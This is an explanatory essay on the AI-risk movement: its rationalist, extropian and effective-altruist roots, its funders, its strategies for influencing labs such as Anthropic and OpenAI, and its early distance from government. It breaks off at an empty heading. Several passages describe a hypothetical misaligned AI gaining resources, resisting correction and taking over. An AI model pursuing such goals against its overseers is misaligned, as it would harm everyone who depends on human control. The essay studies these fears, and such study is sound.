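# The AI-risk movement: its political origins and its attempts to steer AI labs from within

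## Who belongs to the AI-risk community, and what is an insider strategy?

The AI-risk community is a loose set of overlapping networks of people and funders who think artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently escape human control, and who organise to prevent this. It grew out of internet mailing lists of the 1990s, and its funders expect to give away well over a billion dollars in 2026. For most of its history, its members tried to make AI safe from within the companies that build it. They invested in those companies, helped found them, sat on their boards and took jobs in them. They turned to governments in earnest only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

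Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Engineers train these systems rather than write them line by line, and no known method guarantees that a trained system will pursue what its makers or users intend. Finding such a method is the technical problem of alignment. A very capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop, because gaining resources and avoiding interference would help it achieve almost any goal. Competition makes companies more likely to build such a system, since one that stops to check its model may fall behind one that does not. The resulting pressure to cut safety work is called race dynamics. At worst, the outcome would be human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's future potential, and a risk of either is called an existential risk.

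People in the field hold this view in different forms. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, found that seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, while two rejected it. Some interviewees feared a slower decline through extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. Four emphasised careless development by companies. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and nobody was available to take part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in the field and one of the gloomiest.

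"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses it for all efforts to prevent harm from AI systems, including company procedures and government standards. In this sense, an engineer who keeps a hospital's software from assessing patients incorrectly works on AI safety, even if they have never considered human extinction.

### The groups

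The oldest group is the extropians, a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s whose members hoped that technology would free people from biological and political limits. The movement was strongly libertarian in its early years. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's primer for journalists, starts the story with the extropians' mailing list around 1995. Justen's employer takes money from the community's largest funder, as the primer discloses. The list's members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The general mood was impatience for advanced AI, which Yudkowsky shared in 1998. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

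Yudkowsky then became the central figure of the rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from 2006 on. Rationalists study probability and the common errors of human judgement to reason better. In the 2010s LessWrong was one of the few places where people discussed human-level AI as a practical prospect, and several people who went on to run AI companies read it.

Effective altruism (EA), by contrast, grew out of Oxford philosophy. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time, and at first they focused mostly on health and poverty in poor countries. Many of them later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If future people count, then a catastrophe that prevents them from ever existing is about the worst thing that can happen, and by 2019 leading effective altruists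 ranked AI first among such dangers. The movement also brought money through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which made AI risk an official focus in 2016. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance the organization.

Academic researchers have been part of the community since its early years, at Bostrom's institute and later in computer science departments. They were a minority among their colleagues, and Justen notes that many academics still doubt that human-level AI is near. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent academics whose work underlies modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. As the coalition grew, it took on more concerns, which now include mass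 unemployment and the concentration of power in a few firms.

These groups share many members. Paul Christiano, for example, posted often on LessWrong, helped devise the technique of training models on human preferences, and later headed safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. The groups also quarrel, sometimes bitterly. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as just another company building a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one, while people close to Open Philanthropy tend to see it as the cautious developer that might prevent a disaster. When *Big Picture AI Safety* asked specialists about the community's mistakes, some named its support for the leading companies and others named its calls for a pause in AI development. No organisation speaks for all of them, and nobody has the authority to settle such disputes.

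Other critics are outside the community. Researchers on AI ethics and bias, including Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, distrust the same companies but argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

### How large the field is

In 2025, organisations concerned with AI safety employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Such counts are imprecise because they miss people who do safety work at universities and ordinary companies, and include some institutes where only part of the staff deals with extreme risks. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of AI companies' safety staff and concluded in March 2026 that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

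Safety research has spread well beyond the community. It made up 0.3 percent of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3 percent at the two 2026 conferences held by the middle of that year. Only about 16 percent of those 2026 safety papers showed a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

Funding has grown faster than staff. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the online grant-making platform Manifund, lists what each philanthropic funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. As of 1 November 2026, its entries total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because some grants are listed twice and the $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, is based on a target in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. Another $250 million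 is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of its AI grants.

More than half of the expected total comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training people for the field, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, because it draws on the public grant lists of two whole funds. So although the community has no leaders, it relies heavily on one funder, and a change of mind there can determine whether many of its organisations succeed or fail.

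Even the larger sum is small compared with the money in the industry. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its stock-market listing and an accompanying private share sale in November 2026, about 58 times what all these funders together expect to give in the year.

### The three labs

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The community's history runs mainly through three of them:

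- **Google DeepMind**, founded in 2010 as DeepMind, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- **OpenAI**, founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, is now a company in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake beside outside investors. Its shares do not yet trade publicly.
- **Anthropic**, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent and Google around 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). The seven founders together hold about 10 percent, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

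Google thus owns one of the three and a sizeable part of another.

### Four ways in, and the way round

An insider strategy is an attempt to make AI safer through money, board seats, jobs or ownership inside the labs. Each of these gives a different kind of power.

*Investing and founding* means helping other people to start a lab. When few others will fund a lab, early backers can attach conditions to their money and get the founders to listen. Their influence usually shrinks as larger investors arrive. Members of the community took this route with DeepMind and OpenAI, and Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving still buys shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but in October 2026 it announced that by default it would donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding free of any financial interest. Donating the shares also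 means giving up any influence that comes with them.

*Governing* means holding formal power over a lab without managing it, usually through a seat on the board. Unlike researchers, directors can dismiss the chief executive. But they rely on the chief executive for much of what they know about the company, and their decisions may be reversed if staff and investors refuse to accept them.

*Working as staff* is by far the most common route. Safety researchers inside a lab can test models before release, argue for delay and, as a last resort, resign. They can also ask for resources, though management can later withdraw them. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits these researchers with winning a significant share of computing power for alignment research.

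*Building one's own lab* puts people who worry about AI risk in charge of the company, and Anthropic is the main example. Its founders can decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to sell. But they have to fund the next one by competing with other AI companies, and their company adds to that competition.

One person may take several of these routes. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and long ran it, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

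An outside strategy puts pressure on the labs through law, protest, litigation or public opinion. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced systems, uses this strategy, as did the activist who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Transformer also counts jobs in government and think tanks as part of the community's "inside game", since they too rely more on expertise and access than on crowds. The narrower meaning, which covers only work inside the labs, is more useful for judging influence over companies, because an employee has to persuade a lab, while an official who drafts a law can compel it to act. Some people move from an inside strategy to an outside one, such as a researcher who resigns and then testifies to a parliament.

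### Four tests of success

Claims that a strategy "worked" are hard to check. A lab gains from looking careful whether or not it is, and critics use the term "safetywashing" for safety work that serves as cover while development continues at full speed. People who spent years at a lab also have reason to believe their work made a difference. Four tests help in judging these claims, and they apply equally to a board seat, a research job and a street protest.

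The *cost* test is whether the attempt changed a decision in a way that made the company give something up, such as an earlier release, a customer, or computing power that could have gone into a better product. Companies often agree to changes that require no sacrifice, so their agreement reveals little about anyone's influence. Work that helps both safety and sales, such as research that makes a chatbot more obedient and more pleasant to use, does poorly on this test. Such work may be valuable, but it doesn't show that insiders could have stopped the company from doing what it wanted.

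The effect of an attempt also depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this, so the best available evidence is indirect: what the company had planned beforehand, what rivals with fewer worried employees did in the same position, and whether customers or regulators were about to demand the same change. Insiders may have had less influence than it seems, if the change would have happened anyway, or more, because a director who privately talks a chief executive out of a reckless plan may leave no trace of it.

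*Durability* is whether the change lasted after the people who won it left or money grew tight. In policy, for example, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set up a transparency regime that safety advocates welcomed, but the Trump administration rescinded the order.

The fourth test, *spread*, is whether other companies copied the change. Spread matters more in AI than in most industries because one careful lab does little good if a careless one builds the dangerous system. Much of the hope people have for Anthropic depends on other labs following its example. A typical example of a change that can spread is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a lab's published commitment to tie stronger safeguards to defined levels of model capability. Other labs call theirs frontier safety frameworks. If a rival adopts the document but leaves out the commitment, little of the change has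 spread.

The four tests do not measure harm. An attempt could pass them all and still have helped start a company that the world would be safer without, so any gain has to be weighed against that possibility.

An invented case shows how the tests work together. A lab called Corvane plans to release a model in March. Its safety team finds that the model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers, and persuades the chief executive to wait eight weeks while engineers build a filter. He also promises that every later model will wait for the same check. Meanwhile, a competitor signs two customers that Corvane had expected to win, so the attempt passes the cost test. It does less well on the counterfactual test, because Corvane's insurer had already demanded a filter by July. The team therefore kept an unfiltered model off the market for only four months. Two years later,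 the filter is still in use, but a new chief executive has dropped the promise about later models. Two rivals have copied the filter, which is cheap, but none has copied the wait. The safety team can fairly claim those four months and a filter that two competitors now use, which is less than the delay, filter and new rule that Corvane's press office could truthfully have announced.

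## Where did the movement's political ideas come from?

The movement's political ideas came from two overlapping groups that never merged. Libertarian futurists, organised from California in the 1990s, distrusted the state and trusted people who build technology. Philosophers around Oxford developed the concept of existential risk, and some of them were willing to consider world government. People from both groups wrote to the same mailing list but disagreed about who should control a dangerous technology.

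### Order without a planner

Max More, a British philosopher, moved to Los Angeles in 1987. He helped launch the journal *Extropy* a year later and then co-founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the mailing list. He used "extropy" to mean a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropians hoped to defeat ageing, copy their minds into computers and settle space, and they expected this to change society enormously. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that people with such aims should be constrained by respect for spontaneous order.

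A spontaneous order is a pattern that emerges from many people's separate choices, without anyone designing it. The economist Friedrich Hayek explained the idea with the price of tin. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No planning office could collect all the knowledge behind their decisions. Max More saw the same principle in evolution, ecosystems and the brain.

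In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) wrote that no group of experts could understand and control a whole economy, and he rejected coercion even for a person's own protection. He expected societies to replace democracy, as they had replaced feudalism, with a system in which individuals share power and the market coordinates their plans. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private firms could supply even courts and police. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that he proposed privatising the air to deal with pollution.

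More also favoured the "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he wanted individuals to judge the risks for themselves. That rule suits someone who tries an untested drug on himself, because he bears most of the danger, but it gives little guidance about a machine that could kill people who never agreed to have it built.

Some list members challenged the theory itself. In August 1996 More claimed that governments result from a kind of spontaneous order but are not examples of one. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) quoted a member, Sarah Marr, who asked whether he was defining spontaneous order by what extropians found desirable. It was a good question, because if a state can arise without a designer, praising institutions for being undesigned is no argument against the state. A week later More (1996) wrote that the discussion had encouraged him to think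 further about the principle.

More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0, then replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society". He now endorsed the rule of law and described law and government as "means to happiness and progress". He cut the praise of market prices and the forecast that democracy would give way to something better, but he still opposed central control by experts. Some members missed the older text. In October 2000 Elaine Walker urged the mailing list to reread it, which she said had more "grit" and sounded less politically correct. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, invited her to try a set of principles of his own.

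The extropians were at their most libertarian in the early and middle 1990s, but even then they differed among themselves. Robin Hanson, an economist, brought them "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed questions so that the odds can replace an expert committee's verdict. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later joined Bostrom's Oxford institute, was also interested in what spontaneous order meant for AI and medicine, though he conceded in an exchange with More (1996) that its social meaning produced the most postings.

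### The institute that wanted to go faster

Eliezer Yudkowsky tied the libertarian strand to a single goal, the Singularity. He meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which, the novelist Vernor Vinge had argued, nobody could predict the course of history. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to the Extropians list that volunteers develop open-source AI, which would spark an AI industry. The target date for the Singularity was 2010 if work began soon.

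In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traced his movement's politics to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction". Anarcho-capitalists want markets to replace the state entirely. But he added that a heritage isn't an argument, and he offered several arguments of his own in a text he revised in April 2001.

He argued for speed partly because he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to cause a short war across the whole planet. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because it could at least have a conscience. He also opposed delay because about 150,000 people died every day, and he thought a superintelligence might end death.

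Given that fear, it would have been natural to campaign against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky refused, for four reasons:

- For every enthusiast who loved AI and dreaded nanotechnology, another felt the reverse. If each tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose to people who had thought less about the future.
- A ban in the Western democracies would hand the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
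- Fear spreads, and a Congress that had learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI.
- No one could be sure enough of their own judgement to stop other people's research. He himself might need nanotechnology to build the hardware for AI.

He allowed one exception, which was that governments should stop dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons from proliferating once they existed.

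The second reason is the strongest. Anyone who doubts that a ban can cover the whole world has to take it seriously, whether or not they are libertarian. The third is tactical and matters only to people who already think AI shouldn't be regulated.

Yudkowsky was never a straightforward follower of Rand. He called the selfish philosophies common among transhumanists part of an "overreaction" to communism, and insisted that a true Singularitarian must want the benefits of the Singularity for everybody, just as a true libertarian wants liberty for everybody. He was more extreme about organisations, which he considered a shared delusion with no moral authority. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan and Bob hires Carol, he wrote, none of them owes the others gratitude or obedience, since each is using the others to reach the same goal. He admitted that he did not yet know how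 well this would work. A quarter of a century later, the field relies on one large funder, and its grantees find it hard to ignore that funder's opinions.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute aimed to build smarter-than-human AI, which its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now campaigns to stop. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's creation had made much of the plan obsolete.

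Within months, Yudkowsky began to focus on the danger of AI. He had once been certain that a superintelligent mind would also be supremely ethical. By April 2001 he thought this was only probable, and he no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness to humans. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described design features that might make an advanced AI benevolent.

This changed his view of AI more than his view of politics. He had come to see that a superintelligence could go wrong, but he treated this as a design problem for the builders to solve, with no obvious part for a regulator. The institute kept this outlook for years, and in early 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

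### A philosopher's case for world government

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted a transhumanism that universities would take seriously and that people could support without being libertarians. James Hughes, a sociologist who later ran the association, called his position "democratic transhumanism". He wanted regulators to check that enhancement technologies were safe and public health systems to make them available to everyone.

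Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the movement its central concept, and its reasoning leads away from More's. Bostrom argued that societies normally learn to handle dangers by trial and error, as when a bridge falls and they build a better one, but that nobody can learn from extinction this way. Markets will also supply too little protection, because it benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, and most of the beneficiaries haven't been born. He concluded that states would have to act together, and that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for ignoring a major existential risk. As a last resort, he was prepared to accept a powerful country or coalition acting alone against another state. He also recommended that governments slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice two years earlier.

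Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a global dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could end arms races, because it would have no rivals. It could also make a mistake permanent, and Bostrom's list of existential risks included a repressive world regime. He did not think a singleton was always good, but he thought some problems might have no other solution, a view that an extropian of the 1990s could hardly have accepted.

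The two strands met on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute that began there in 2008. Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations traded across a whole economy, and that AI would follow the same pattern. His position extends the old idea of spontaneous order to AI. If he was right, no single project would get very far ahead, and contracts and property rights might be enough to manage the change. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could overtake everyone else in days or weeks. Whoever built it would then decide the future for the rest of humanity, an outcome very like a singleton. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about this has a strong reason to care who builds the machine, even if they also share Hanson's liking for markets.

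Effective altruism reached the same subject by a different route. It started from Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give up luxuries to save strangers from famine. Rand, by contrast, considered altruism a vice. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. Bostrom, whose institute was also at Oxford, had argued in 2003 that the number of possible future lives made even a slight reduction in existential risk enormously valuable. People used to comparing charities by lives saved per dollar could follow that calculation, and it later became a central argument for longtermism.

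This argument depends little on a view of the state. But it encouraged a habit of asking what an extra donation or a career could achieve, which suits private philanthropy better than party politics.

### Peter Thiel's money, and his break with the movement

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, helped fund the institute's first Singularity Summit in 2006. A year later he hosted a party for the second summit at his home in San Francisco. *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, introduces him as an adviser to the institute and a self-described libertarian. He later invested in DeepMind. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) recounts that he spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. He also funded seasteading, the project of founding settlements at sea, and research on ageing.

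MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation as a past donor that gave $1,627,000 in total, a large sum for a small institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, gave almost exactly as much, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $5.4 million. Open Philanthropy gave $15.9 million, nearly ten times Thiel's total. Thiel helped keep the institute going in its early years, but later donors paid for far more of its work.

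Thiel gave his own account of the break in a talk that circulated in January 2023. He recalled that the institute had once pushed for faster progress with a little care. When he met its people again around 2015, they seemed less keen to hurry, and he came to think they had moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fears were well known by then, and Thiel objected to where those fears led.

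These ideas led some in the movement to consider drastic measures. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if a cheap invention could ever let a few people destroy civilisation, preventing it might require intensive surveillance and effective world governance. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international halt to large AI training runs, with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Thiel responded in religious terms in a lecture on 15 September 2025. He said that the Antichrist of the 21st century was "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg, according to recordings described in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

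An old libertarian fear underlies Thiel's theology. He identifies the Antichrist with a "one-world state" that takes power by promising safety, and he counts Bostrom among its helpers. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, a hostile essay, replies that Thiel's own technology is helping to bring about the big government he warns of. That may make Thiel inconsistent, but it doesn't answer his question of who would restrain an authority strong enough to halt AI everywhere. Bostrom had worried about the same problem in 2002.

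A year later, in lectures in Nashville in autumn 2026, Thiel widened his attack to Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV, accusing them of using fears about AI to make themselves popular. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon* reported this from recordings obtained by Politico.

Thiel's views had changed less than those of the people he once funded. In 2025, his hostility to regulation was closer to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 than Yudkowsky's own views were by then.

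### How many of them were libertarians?

Founders and donors can be studied through their essays and bank transfers, and surveys give some idea of everyone else's politics. The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed LessWrong readers in most years between 2009 and 2014 and asked them to choose one of five political labels, each with a short description. Libertarians, for instance, were described as socially permissive and wanting little or no redistribution of wealth, with the US Libertarian Party as the example.

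| Label chosen | 2011 (1,090 respondents) | 2014 (1,503 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 34.5% | 27.7% |
| Libertarian | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Socialist (2011) or social democratic (2014) | 26.6% | 38.9% |
| Conservative | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Communist | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Libertarians were not the largest group in either year. Liberals and socialists together outnumbered them by nearly two to one in 2011, and liberals and social democrats together did so by more than five to two in 2014. Libertarians were still far more common among LessWrong readers than in the general public. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that about 11 percent of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. The two results are not strictly comparable, because many LessWrong readers lived outside the United States and the LessWrong survey offered only five labels.

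Between the two surveys, Alexander renamed the option that described Scandinavian countries from "socialist" to "social democratic", a label many people are more comfortable with. The new name may also have caused part of that option's rise and part of the fall in the other two large groups.

Among effective altruists, the libertarian share was much smaller. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, surveyed 2,513 of them in 2019. About 72 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3 percent on the right or centre-right. Fewer than one in ten chose "libertarian", which was a separate option. In the 2022 survey, which had more than 3,500 respondents, about three-quarters were on the left or centre-left.

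All these respondents were volunteers, and the keenest members were probably more likely to answer. The surveys also covered people who read a blog or identified with effective altruism, many of whom had nothing to do with AI. Political labels are also a poor guide to people's views on a particular policy. For example, someone can vote for high taxes and generous welfare while doubting that any government agency understands neural networks.

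Libertarianism was strongest among the people who wrote the movement's first texts and gave it its first ideas about technology and the state, but the movement as a whole was not libertarian. More's early principles and those Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 are plainly libertarian, and Hanson's proposals lean the same way, while Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill came from another tradition. Thiel, an early donor, was a libertarian, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who later gave far more, committed $20 million in 2016 to helping Democrats defeat Donald Trump. Among the rank and file, libertarians were a large minority on LessWrong and a small one in effective altruism.

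### The eugenics charge

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the movement's origins further back. In a 2024 article, they grouped seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope that humans will spread through space and remake it.) Gebru and Torres argue that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

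Their argument starts with Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists gave up state control of breeding and relied on technologies that individuals could choose. But on this account, they still ranked people by intelligence and hoped for a superior successor to present-day humans. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) summarises and endorses the thesis, including its claim about AI companies. According to that claim, people who expect utopia or apocalypse from a technology will try to build it first, so the fear of disaster drives the race instead of slowing it.

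Some of the evidence is uncomfortable for the movement. In a 1996 email to the Extropians list, Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. According to Bostrom, an Oxford University investigation concluded that he did not hold racist views.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible existential risks. The worry was that less gifted people have more children, though he expected other developments to make the issue irrelevant before it could matter. He also counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but could never become posthuman. Someone without transhumanist hopes might not consider that a catastrophe.

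Silva then tests whether the field ignores racism, using 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 that a language model classed as safety research, eight mentioned race and none focused on it. The method partly explains this result. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the "ethics" class included discrimination, so a study mainly about racism would almost never count as safety research. Still, it is striking that so few safety papers mentioned race even in passing.

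The movement's origins may not explain this, since few recent safety papers show a link to any known safety organisation or funder, and many of their authors have presumably never read an extropian text.

Transhumanists on the left have disputed the thesis. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory, because it turns groups with incompatible beliefs into a single plot and leaves out the long history of socialist futurism. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in 2024 that the label obscures real disagreements between the people it covers. Thiel and Yudkowsky, for example, came out of the same small scene, but Thiel now compares Yudkowsky to the Antichrist.

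Both sides can cite the early documents. Max More rejected all coercion, including the kind used in compulsory sterilisation. Yudkowsky wrote that people who wanted the Singularity only for a chosen few would be "correctly called Nazis". Gebru and Torres can answer that they are criticising the newer, voluntary kind of eugenics, and that a promise to improve everybody still assumes someone knows which traits are improvements.

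AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, which makes these questions harder to settle. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers from the two fields and found that about 83 percent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

Shared ancestry can show where a movement got its vocabulary and which questions its founders thought worth asking, but not that a present-day belief is false or that the people who hold it share their predecessors' motives. A better test is to remove the inherited assumption and see whether the argument still works. The fear that a very capable AI might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction requires no premise about heredity or differences between human groups, and no commitment to the transhumanist ideal. The claim that humanity's greatest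 value is in its posthuman future is much harder to support without that ideal.

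## Why did it keep its distance from government until 2022?

Before ChatGPT, few members of the AI-risk community asked governments to restrict AI. The libertarianism the community inherited explains part of this, but most effective altruists were on the left, and Bostrom had recommended in 2002 that states slow down dangerous technologies. Even people who didn't object to regulation in general found reasons to avoid it for AI, some of which remain more convincing than others.

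### How many people have to cooperate?

The most developed argument comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies by how many people have to go along with them:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. Giving up AI research altogether is an example.
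- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the world's governments.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task, such as building a safe AI.

Yudkowsky thought strategies that needed everyone's cooperation were impossible. Those that needed only a majority sometimes succeeded, he thought, but they took decades, a lot of luck and a public already willing to listen. He warned that history books focus on the movements that changed something and leave out the far larger number that achieved nothing. He wrote that people shouldn't attempt such a campaign unless they were willing to spend their whole lives on it, and that even one lifetime wouldn't be enough. Raising a hundred million dollars was hard, in his view, but much easier than changing global politics.

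His choice also depended on what AI would be like. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, and a majority of safe AIs could restrain a few dangerous ones, it would be enough for most researchers to behave well. Laws could help in that case, for instance by making researchers publish their safety plans or penalising those whose systems caused harm.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to jump ahead suddenly, a view he also defended against Hanson. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1965 proposal by I. J. Good. On this view, the first machine to make the jump could kill everyone if it was dangerous, so a law would not help if even one researcher in 100 disobeyed it. A safe machine could prevent dangerous successors. One team would therefore need to succeed only once, but it would have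 to do so on its first attempt and before anyone less careful built such a machine.

He also thought technical safety work would still be useful if he was wrong about the jump and AI developed more slowly, whereas a plan designed for slow development would fail disastrously if the jump came.

This argument is careful, but it covers only voluntary cooperation. A law can also compel people who refuse, so a majority with inspectors and police can sometimes get close to unanimous compliance. In 2008 there was good reason to doubt that this would work for AI, because nobody knew how much hardware a dangerous system would need. A small team might have been able to build one with computers it could buy anywhere. The most capable models have since needed huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to find and count than small teams of programmers.

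The argument also assumes that the local task is possible. Yudkowsky never managed it, and he now supports an approach he once ruled out. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He still believes that one defector could doom everybody, so he wants states to enforce the ban everywhere. He also writes that some politicians have proved far more sensible than the angry libertarian books of his youth had led him to believe.

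### Research first, rules later

For much of the period, the community saw AI risk as a technical problem that needed researchers. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of strategy posts on LessWrong, listed options such as raising awareness, forming a team to build "Friendly AI" (Yudkowsky's term for a safe superintelligence), studying ways to confine an AI, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The series stressed that nobody could run several intelligence explosions to compare strategies, so the strategy had to be thought through beforehand.

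A regulator who wanted to require safe AI in 2008 would have had trouble writing the rule, since nobody could describe a safe design. That is a serious objection to a safety standard, but a much weaker one to a limit on how fast AI is developed. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to know how to make AI safe, and it might give researchers time to find out. But people who thought human-level AI was decades away, and who could find only a few researchers to work on making it safe, needed money and mathematicians and had little use for extra time.

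### Politics as a danger to clear thinking

Many rationalists also distrusted politics itself. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers. Once they have picked a side, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because conceding a point feels like betrayal. He attributed this to evolution, since being on the wrong side of a dispute in a prehistoric band could get a person killed.

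Yudkowsky gave an example from AI. In a standard automated-reasoning puzzle, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and the task is to decide whether Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist. A Republican student who reads it may mainly learn that the field looks down on Republicans. Yudkowsky advised writers who needed a political example to use Louis XVI instead.

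The essay is about how to teach and discuss reasoning, and Yudkowsky wrote in it that he was not telling anyone to be apolitical. Some readers still took it to mean that LessWrong should avoid politics. Others found this odd on a site where people debated how a superintelligence should weigh the values of everyone on Earth.

The advice is sensible for a discussion forum, but it is a poor reason to leave AI to private companies, because who controls a very powerful machine is a political question no matter who answers it. Employees and investors take sides too. Avoiding politics for fifteen years probably also kept the movement from getting good at it, but nobody has measured how many people the custom discouraged from policy careers.

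### What the survey of 2013 found

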